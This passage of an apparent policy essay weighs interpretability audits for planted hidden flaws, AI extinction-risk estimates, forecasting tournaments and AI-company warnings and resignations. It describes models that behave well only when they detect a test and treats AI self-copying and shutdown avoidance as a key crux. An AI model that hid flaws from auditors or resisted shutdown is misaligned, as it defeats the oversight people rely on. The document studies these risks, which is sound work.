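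It isn't clear how far such results apply to flaws that nobody planted. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that an investigator who had no tools for looking inside the model did better the more readily the model put its planted bias into words, with a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would be perfect. An audit's success rate therefore depends partly on how someone planted the flaw, and a natural flaw might be easier or harder to find.

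For a legislator, the important case is an audit that finds nothing. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw (an invented figure). Suppose also that an audit finds such flaws 58% of the time, as the best one in AuditBench did, and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance of a flaw is still

$\frac{0.10 \times 0.42}{0.10 \times 0.42 + 0.90} \approx 0.045$

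A clean audit by chat alone would leave it at about 6.7%. Even these figures are generous, because every model in AuditBench had a flaw and the investigator always made ten guesses, as it presumably would have for a model without a flaw. The published audits are far from meeting Anthropic's stated goal that by 2027 interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems".

### Why an inside story persuades

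Non-experts have a further reason for caution. In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues gave people explanations of psychological findings, such as the "curse of knowledge", our tendency to overestimate how many others know what we know. The good explanations gave a reason, for instance that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view, while the bad ones only restated the finding. Half of each kind also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe, which added nothing to the explanation.

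Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) summarise the results in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*. Adding irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and to 22 students taking a neuroscience class, but not to 48 experts. The experts liked good explanations less when the neuroscience was added.

Väth and colleagues ran their own version online with 430 people and found that the neuroscience raised ratings mainly among those with less expertise. They also describe a meta-analysis of 60 experiments, with 13,800 participants, that found a mild effect on laypeople. But the effect isn't universal. When Väth and colleagues had 887 biology and biochemistry students rate explanations of the curse of knowledge, the good explanation scored 0.83 without neuroscience and only 0.28 with it, on a scale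 from −2 to 2. *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* finds little support for the idea that pictures of brains are unusually persuasive.

These experiments are about brains, so it is only a reasonable guess that the same effect occurs with AI. The guess is reasonable because interpretability also offers technical terms, coloured diagrams and the promise of seeing what is really going on. Without its reference to a feature, the sentence "The chatbot gave bad advice because its agreeableness feature was active" means that the chatbot gave bad advice because it was being agreeable. Mentioning the feature adds something only if researchers have shown, for example, that turning it down makes the advice better. A reader can test any such report by crossing out the words about features and circuits and asking what the full report lets her predict that the shortened one doesn't.

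### Why a test result usually deserves more weight

An outsider has reason to trust a score on a well-described test more than an explanation of a model's insides, even though explanations are what everybody says is missing. The score is close to what she wants to know, and other people can often run the test again. To accept the explanation, she has to trust the tool, the names researchers gave to the features, their choice of examples and their generalization from a few prompts. She can check hardly any of this herself. The finding may also be out of date, because nobody knows how much of what Lindsey and colleagues saw in a small model from 2024 is still true of Claude Fable 5.2.

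The probe for harmful requests is an exception, because Smith and colleagues tested it like any other detector. Although the probe reads activations, the evidence for it is ordinary black-box evidence, so a company could rely on it for similar requests without knowing what it had picked up inside the model.

Other interpretability findings would deserve more weight if researchers used them to predict, in writing, how a model would behave on prompts nobody had tried, and if those predictions beat ones based on the model's past behaviour. Audits would be more convincing if some of the models had nothing wrong with them, the investigators didn't know which, and someone outside the company kept the answers. Outsiders would also need enough access to repeat the work on current models. A method with that kind of record could help a regulator assess a model that behaves well only when it detects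 a test, which more tests of the same kind could not do.

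## How much weight does an estimate of AI risk deserve?

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and said of the probability, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as adding that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He was supporting a colleague who had just resigned.

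Other well-known estimates run from almost zero to almost 100%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, 10% to 25% from Amodei, and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning pioneer of neural networks. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton said that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". Part of the disagreement is over definitions, because some of these people mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

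Listeners also interpret the figures differently. Inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Most people, though, would treat a 10% chance of a crash as a reason not to board a plane.

### What such a number can rest on

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident by counting accidents among similar drivers. No large asteroid has hit the Earth in recorded history, but astronomers can infer how often large impacts happen from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and they can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the asteroid example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay for AI as Normal Technology, and point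 out that people estimating AI risk have neither a similar record of past events nor similar physics to work from.

titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, considers counting deaths caused by AI and extending the trend, as analysts do with terrorist attacks. There have been too few deaths to give a good trend line, and the line would describe today's AI. Hubinger is worried about later systems. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'* reports that he called the risk from existing models "low" and warned about future ones that might improve themselves.

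People who estimate the risk therefore have to combine weaker kinds of support. Trends in test scores and computing power give some reason to expect much more capable models. Concluding that those models would be dangerous takes a separate argument, often the one about instrumental convergence. Estimators also use analogies, such as the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and then rely on judgement to turn all this into a number.

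Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 50% chance that its makers would fail to align it, and a 40% chance that an unaligned one would kill everybody. (These figures are invented, and Hubinger may reason quite differently.) The risk is

$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.10$

A more relaxed person might say 20%, 20% and 10%, which gives 0.4%. A more worried one might say 80% for each, which gives 51%. None of these inputs is absurd, yet the results differ by a factor of more than a hundred. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates used conditional probabilities to estimate about a 1.6% chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warned that a single average is misleading when the inputs are this uncertain.

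### What could show that Hubinger is wrong?

If AI kills everyone by 2036, nobody will be left to score the forecast. If it doesn't, Hubinger can fairly say that he thought survival was the likelier outcome. Suppose a listener is undecided between his 10% and a sceptic's 0.1%, with a credence of 0.5 that each is the right figure. After ten years without a catastrophe, her credence in Hubinger's figure should be

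$\frac{0.5 \times 0.90}{0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.999} \approx 0.47$

A decade of survival would hardly change a non-expert's mind about which expert had been right. Calibration doesn't help either, because it takes many forecasts to show that events given a 10% chance happen about a tenth of the time.

Parts of the estimate are easier to test. If progress stalled for five years, superintelligence by 2036 would look less likely. If researchers found a way of aligning models that hostile outside experts repeatedly failed to break, the chance that alignment fails should fall too. Such evidence can count against Hubinger's estimate only if he says beforehand how much it would change his mind. Otherwise, his 10% is best taken as a report of how worried a well-informed person is, not as a measurement. That report is still worth having, particularly when the person works for a company that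 would prefer to reassure its customers.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most thorough attempt to improve on isolated opinions ran from June to October 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to forecast more accurately, brought together 169 people. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or other dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, generalists chosen for their accuracy in earlier tournaments.

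The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage tournament in which participants made their own forecasts, then refined them in teams, writing out their reasons and trying to persuade one another. The organisers paid for good reasoning as well as accuracy. They could not wait until 2100 to score the long-range questions, so they rewarded participants for predicting how others would answer them. This gives people a reason to think carefully, but it can also reward them for guessing what everyone else believes.

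These were the estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, as Narayanan and Kapoor report them:

| Group | Lower quarter at or below | Median | Upper quarter at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The median AI expert's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the median superforecaster's. The experts also disagreed widely among themselves, with the estimate at their 75th percentile 48 times the one at their 25th. For extinction from any cause, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives medians of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war, which suggests that a general sense of the world's fragility affected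 all their answers.

Four months of argument changed few minds, even among the most active participants. Some later gave reasons in comments on the announcement. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details by then, and others thought written comments were a poor way to settle such complicated questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people may also look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they won't soon be embarrassed by the outcome. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. This fits that explanation, but they may simply have expected the danger to come late.

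The experts weren't a random sample. Readers of the full report noted that 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Estimates can also depend on how a question is worded. In a separate survey, members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when asked for percentages. An employee of the institute guessed that wording affected the tournament's participants less. That is plausible, but even a thousandfold change would be far larger than the roughly eightfold gap between the two groups on AI.

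### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened on three language-model benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils:

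| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters and experts made the opposite mistake about green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

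Individual forecasters were less accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend. A legislator who wants to know next year's test scores should therefore start from the trend and prefer the median of a group to one famous person's guess.

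The most important result for risk estimates is that accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with forecasters' views about long-run risk. Track records were supposed to be the best way for a non-expert to choose between experts. But the most accurate forecasters didn't lean toward high or low estimates of the risk from AI, so their records don't help a non-expert choose between 3% and 0.38%. If most of them had put the risk near 0.1%, or most had put it near 10%, she would have had some reason to follow them.

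It also weakens a common reason for preferring the lower figure. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that if anyone's estimates deserved weight, it was the superforecasters', because domain experts had forecast worse in earlier research. In this tournament the two groups tied. AI surprised the experts less, but that is a weak reason to prefer their estimates, because forecasting benchmark scores is very different from forecasting whether a very capable system would kill people. Thirty-eight questions are also too few to rule out a weak connection. More answers are due in 2030, which is late for anyone deciding about AI now. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned before the tournament began that feedback would be slow and that good short-run proxies for the long run would be hard to find.

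### Where the two sides part

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed, and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The project's funder and people in effective altruism had recommended the eleven concerned participants, all of them domain experts. The question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

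The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. At the end each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that fall had nothing to do with the sceptics' arguments, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk.

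The organisers asked both groups to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds, usually by 2030. In one of their illustrations, a concerned person starts at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance that some event will happen. If it happens she will drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't she will rise to 29.7%. Her expected figure is still 25%:

$0.2 \times 0.062 + 0.8 \times 0.297 \approx 0.25$

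A good crux is a question whose answer would change people's estimates a lot, and ideally bring the two sides closer together. One of the best they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even learning the answer to this would, on average, narrow the gap between the two sides only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

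Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at almost all economically important thinking by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. For the next thousand years, the groups gave much closer estimates of the chance of some very bad outcome, such as extinction or a large fall in population or well-being. The concerned group put it at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. They said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views. The break-in at Hugging Face comes fairly close to such a demonstration, so the same sceptics might no longer say 0.12%.

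Field found a similar split among the AI experts he surveyed in 2025. Some saw future AI as a tool that people could control, and others saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Those who expected AI to remain a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that people could always switch it off and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Asked to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics averaged 2.93. Field also gave each participant one of four texts to read: three warnings about technology, one of them by a leading AI researcher, and an ordinary news article. Participants' opinions barely changed, whichever text they read. Most participants (77%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who thought such risks were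 overstated.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found in *Why They Disagree* that AI optimists and pessimists disagree more about causes and forecasts than about values. They used language models to break the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises, and compared the two groups. In thousands of pairs of conflicting arguments about existential risk, 40.1% of the basic disagreements were about what causes what, 25.7% were about forecasts, and 11.1% were about values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI's abilities will arrive slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

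Podcast guests aren't typical experts, and the method can only analyse what the language models extracted, including premises the guests left unstated. But the adversarial collaboration reached much the same conclusion using a very different method. This is partly encouraging, because evidence can settle a dispute about causes in a way that it can't settle one about values. However, AI researchers say they can't answer most of the causal questions here, such as how training shapes a model's aims and how those aims carry over to new situations. Doctors can use trials to find out whether a drug works without knowing how it works, but researchers can't test the risk of extinction that way.

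### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore these probabilities. They argue that without past cases or a theory, forecasters are guessing, and that decimal places disguise this. They read the reasons tournament participants gave in writing and found the same kind of speculation other people engage in. They also think the guesses are probably too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it and then spend their time with others who agree.

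Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a superb track record couldn't reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one always reports it while the other never goes below 1%. The second overstates a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold, yet scores almost as well, because such events hardly ever happen and a forecast of 1% is nearly as good as a forecast of zero when they don't. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with one common scoring rule, and about a trillion with another.

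They also argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept, and that "an expert feels that the risk is 10%" isn't one. They don't object to forecasts of benchmark scores or economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the numbers are unreliable, and the tournament's later results support them. What a government should do as a result is less clear. One reader of the essay replied that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary, let alone that it would probably increase the risk, as they also say. A legislator who won't estimate the risk still has to vote, and if she votes as though the danger were negligible, she has in effect estimated it. Narayanan and Kapoor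 answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That principle is reasonable for drastic measures, but it has less force against measures that impose little burden.

People who disagree about how large the risk is may still agree about what to do. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

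### One decision across a range from 0.1% to 10%

Suppose the legislator has to vote on three measures, and every figure in this example is invented. She puts the loss from an AI catastrophe at $50 trillion and thinks the chance of one in the next decade is somewhere between 0.1% and 10%. If a measure removes a share $r$ of a risk $p$, and the loss would be $L$, its expected benefit is

$p \times r \times L$

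The measure is worth its cost $C$ when $p$ is greater than $C / (rL)$.

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Benefit at 0.1% | Benefit at 1% | Benefit at 10% | Worth it above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests and emergency plans | $1 billion | 5% | $2.5 billion | $25 billion | $250 billion | 0.04% |
| A long pause in training larger models | $1 trillion | 50% | $25 billion | $250 billion | $2.5 trillion | 4% |
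| A ban on all AI | $10 trillion | 90% | $45 billion | $450 billion | $4.5 trillion | 22% |

The legislator can vote for the tests and against the ban without deciding who is right about the risk, because she would vote the same way at every figure in her range. But some figures in the range would justify a pause and others wouldn't. If she gives equal weight to 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the average is 3.7%, just short of the 4% she needs to vote for a pause. Nine-tenths of that average comes from the 10%, so her vote on the pause depends almost entirely on how seriously she takes people like Hubinger.

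The shares of risk removed are also guesses. If the tests removed only 1% of the risk, they would be worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe were above 0.2%, and the bottom of her range would no longer support them. If a pause made catastrophe more likely, for instance by handing the lead to a more reckless developer, it would be a mistake at any probability. Much of the argument about restricting AI is about whether restrictions would raise or lower the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor believe restrictions would backfire, so they would have reason to oppose a pause even if they accepted Hubinger's 10%.

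The size of the loss matters too. Someone who counts all the people who would never be born might multiply the $50 trillion by a thousand, which would make even the ban worth it at 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. A legislator who finds it hard to accept a ban on these grounds can leave such enormous losses out, but that is a value judgement that forecasters can't make for her.

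She could also put off part of the decision about the pause by voting now for the power to impose one and writing down what would trigger its use, such as an independent finding that a model can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Such a finding was among the best cruxes in the adversarial collaboration, and both sides agreed that it was relevant.

### Experts who give a number and no reasons

In *Black-Box Expertise and AI Discourse*, Boyd (2023) objects to experts who publish a conclusion but withhold the evidence or reasoning behind it. One of his examples is Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had spoken of "a 50/50 chance of catastrophe" soon after AI reaches human level. Boyd worries that outsiders identify experts partly by how they explain themselves and answer criticism, so outsiders given only a number can hardly tell an expert from a non-expert with strong opinions.

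An expert can deserve trust without giving reasons, as Ramanujan did, but only if other people can check enough of the answers. People can't do that with predictions of extinction, so they have to rely more on the expert's reasons, which can be useful without being conclusive. In September 2026, Christiano, by then on OpenAI's board, wrote that he expected people to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence without more robust alignment. A listener can examine each half of this conditional claim. She can ask what would count as robust alignment and how anyone would know it had been achieved.

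Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests that the legislator also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those sides, the chance of rolling a star is one in three. But you have definite evidence of only one star, and the three sides you haven't seen could all have stars too, so the true chance could be anywhere from one in six to four in six.

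Lohn writes an expert's position as three shares that add up to 1, for evidence of catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. If $C$ is the first share and $N$ the second, the probability is

$\frac{C}{C + N}$

An expert with shares of 0.25, 0.75 and 0 would give a probability of 25%, and so would an expert with shares of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, who knows almost nothing. The legislator should treat these two very differently, since new research could easily change the second expert's mind but would hardly affect the first. Lohn admits that his figures are also attempts to quantify what nobody knows, so the legislator would probably learn more from the experts' explanations than from the three numbers.

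### Can AI forecasters break the tie?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The benchmark's questions come from data series, such as share prices, and from prediction websites. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. It was the first AI system to rank above the median superforecaster on the questions from prediction websites.

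Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had criticised the benchmark earlier in the year in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. It noted that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute must use statistical adjustments to compare people and machines that answered different questions. It added that many questions reward looking up data, and that with so many AI systems entering, one might do well by luck. The company has an obvious interest in the matter, but the institute also warns that the comparison grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The July results address part of the company's criticism, since the questions from prediction websites often require judgement about one-off events.

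Even if AI systems are now the better forecasters, they don't supply an independent estimate of extinction risk. Their language models learned from text that people wrote, including decades of argument about dangerous AI, and a system that searches the web may find the tournament's medians or Hubinger's 10%. Some of the leading systems also come from xAI and Google DeepMind, which build the technology in question. And their track records consist of questions that resolve soon. Among people, accuracy on such questions had no connection with views on long-run risk.

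An AI forecaster would be more useful for questions whose answers would change the experts' estimates of the risk. For example, a legislator could ask several AI systems how likely it is that an outside evaluator will find a model able to avoid shutdown by 2030, save their answers, and later check which forecast was most accurate.

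## How much does agreement among AI experts count?

Agreement among several AI forecasters that learned from the same text is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters. AI researchers also learn from one another, so a legislator who hears that most of them agree about something should ask how they came to agree.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic argument for trusting a majority in 1785. Suppose that three people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and that one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

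$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$

Under the jury theorem, if 101 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the group grows. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and larger groups do even worse. The panels of AI researchers that Wen and colleagues tested did about as well as a coin toss, so larger panels would probably have done no better.

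The theorem also fails when people share their mistakes. Suppose that on 30% of questions all 101 people take their answer from the same influential paper, which is right 60% of the time, and that they judge the other questions for themselves. (These numbers are invented.) Each person is exactly as reliable as before, but the majority is now right only about 87% of the time:

$0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.98 \approx 0.87$

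A million more people would raise this only to 88%, because no number of readers can correct a mistake that they all copied.

Something similar happens when experts estimate a quantity, such as the year in which AI will be able to run a company, and someone averages their answers. Suppose that $n$ experts make errors of the same typical size, and that $r$ is the correlation between any two experts' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent experts:

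$\frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)r}$

If $r$ is 0.3, 100 experts count as $100 / 30.7$, or about three, independent experts. A thousand experts also count as about three, because the result can never exceed $1/r$. The typical error of these 100 experts is only 1.8 times smaller than one expert's, whereas it would be ten times smaller if they were independent.

Nobody knows the correct $r$ for AI experts' long-run opinions, because estimating it would take many scored forecasts. There is some evidence that it isn't small, since experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament both underestimated AI progress. Taking the median of their forecasts helped, but a median can't remove an error that most people make in the same direction.

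### People who repeat a source

Copying is the extreme case of a shared error, and Goldman uses the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Let $X$ mean that the guru believes a claim $H$, and $Y$ that a follower believes it. A listener who learns both should multiply her odds on $H$ by

$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$

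If the guru believes 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones (invented figures again), the first fraction is 3, which raises the listener's credence from 0.5 to 0.75. A blind follower agrees with the guru whether or not the guru is right, so the second fraction is 1 and the follower's agreement leaves the credence at 0.75. The same is true of a follower who repeats only 80% of what the guru believes, as long as he is equally likely to repeat the true claims and the false ones.

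A second person's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Goldman describes two ways this can happen: the second person may have evidence of her own, such as a separate experiment, or she may examine the first expert's reasons and agree only after finding no flaws he missed. If she endorses 90% of his true beliefs and 45% of his false ones, she is twice as likely to agree when he is right, and her agreement raises the listener's credence from 0.75 to about 0.86.

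Some philosophers think Goldman is too strict. Lehrer and Wagner proposed a model in which everyone a listener respects influences her opinion, but Goldman points out that each follower who only repeats a guru would then have as much influence as the guru. John Pollock suggested that, without evidence to the contrary, a listener may assume that experts form their opinions independently, and so may give weight to how many of them agree. Goldman replies that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other. That seems right about AI, where a phrase such as "grown" can spread from one researcher to people at rival companies.

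Lackey has raised a different objection, that real followers are rarely so passive. They choose whom to follow and may stop if that person starts talking nonsense. So if a thousand trained engineers defer to the same colleague, their deference is some evidence that he is good at his job. But a listener who already knows how good he is learns very little more from the thousandth engineer's deference.

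Goldman concludes that a small group can outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable or more independent of one another. If creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, he would not advise a novice to side with the creationists.

### What AI experts share

Engineers who agree that a bridge will hold have read the same textbooks, but each can do the calculation herself, so a second engineer has a good chance of catching the first one's mistake. AI researchers usually have no such calculation, so they have to rely more on their reading and intuitions, and they share much of both.

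AI experts also rely on the same benchmarks. If models behave better in tests than in ordinary use, everyone who judges them by those tests will be too optimistic. Many researchers have also worked for the same companies. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and researchers still move between the two, so agreement between the companies is partly agreement among former colleagues.

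How much agreement counts depends on the claim. If five groups run the same test on a model and get the same score, any fault in the test affects all five results, but each group has seen the result for itself. If five researchers say that advanced AI would resist being switched off, they may all be relying on the argument about instrumental convergence. If so, the legislator has one argument to assess. The researchers' agreement is some evidence for that argument if they looked hard for flaws before accepting it, and she should ask whether they did.

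### Who becomes an AI expert, and what they stand to gain

Experts can also agree because people with similar views chose the same field. Suppose that 10% of capable engineers are very worried about AI, and that they are five times as likely as the others to take a job in AI safety. About 36% of safety researchers would then be very worried before they learned anything on the job. AI companies may instead attract people who expect AI to cure diseases or make its builders rich. To find out how much experts' opinions come from what they learned at work, somebody would have to ask them for their views when they joined and again several years later.

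Interests can push a whole field in one direction. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations had unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies. Part of the gap may be because companies chose better drugs to test, but a gap that large is hard to ignore. Patients' results also constrained those studies, whereas a forecast about superintelligence has much less to constrain it.

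The salaries and shares of AI company staff depend on their employer's success, and the grants and reputations of safety researchers depend on people taking the danger seriously. Goldman warns that a research community competing for money may habitually exaggerate its findings, and that a novice can't discover this by asking another member of the community. A novice learns more from people whose opinions go against their own interests.

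### Are the companies' warnings confessions or advertisements?

A company that says its technology could kill everyone seems to be speaking against its own interest. Courts sometimes give extra weight to such statements because people seldom say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them. But Fortune reports that sceptics see the warnings as promotion that makes the products seem all-powerful. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Fortune published its report.

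Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* fits either reading. Grech (2026) reports in *Dario Is Right* that Amodei called on 12 September for the industry to increase AI's abilities more slowly, so that safety work could catch up. He proposed employee-level access for outside evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually a global agreement that included China. Altman agreed within hours, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." President Trump rejected the idea as a gift to China. A slowdown would delay Anthropic's products, so the proposal looks like a statement against interest. But it would also slow Anthropic's competitors, which might help the company keep its place near the front.

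A company's actions when safety is expensive are better evidence of whether it believes its own warnings. Anthropic's decision to give METR's staff the access Amodei had described was a real concession, but it did not cost the company very much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with taking some stands at substantial cost, though he still thinks its safety culture is inadequate. But in February, Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Delaying a profitable model for months, without knowing whether rivals would do the same, would be much stronger evidence that a company believed its warnings.

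Private documents would also help show whether the warnings are promotion. That would be unlikely if executives sounded as worried in their emails as in their essays, but it would be a good explanation if they joked about frightening customers. The content of a warning also matters. "Our models will soon be superhuman" is good advertising, but shortly before a share sale, a marketing department would not want to publish Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence.

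Both readings can be true, since someone can sincerely fear AI and also notice that the fear attracts investors. Even a sincere warning shows only what the company believes.

### The resignations of autumn 2026

The colleague Hubinger was supporting, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had worked on pre-training for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon criticized the companies' safety work as too weak for the pressure they were under, but didn't call it fake. Coxon also objected to private companies deciding alone whether to build such systems.

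Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he was sincere. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left two months before he would have owned any Anthropic shares, so he had nothing to gain by raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI just as harshly. His resignation is weak evidence of misconduct, because he also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, though he was worried that it would have to.

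*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". It also reports that Coxon's posts were viewed 169 million times, which doesn't make his claims more likely to be true. Hubinger's agreement is better evidence than the views, since he leads research on the problem and could have found Coxon's fears exaggerated. But he and Coxon had the same employer and probably much of the same information, so their agreement counts for less than that of two independent witnesses.

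According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's framework for handling dangerous abilities and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. He left after three and a half years, and wrote in October that OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. He objected to its practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear, and wanted precautions more like those in nuclear power and aviation. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

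Robinson and the spokesperson could both be right about the facts, because a company can sometimes pause and still be too hasty. Outsiders should give a lot of weight to Robinson's account of how OpenAI prepared its reports, because it is first-hand. Whether OpenAI took enough care depends on how dangerous the models are, and his opinion on that is one among many. The legislator could ask him which launch he would have delayed and what checks OpenAI skipped, then ask OpenAI for the records.

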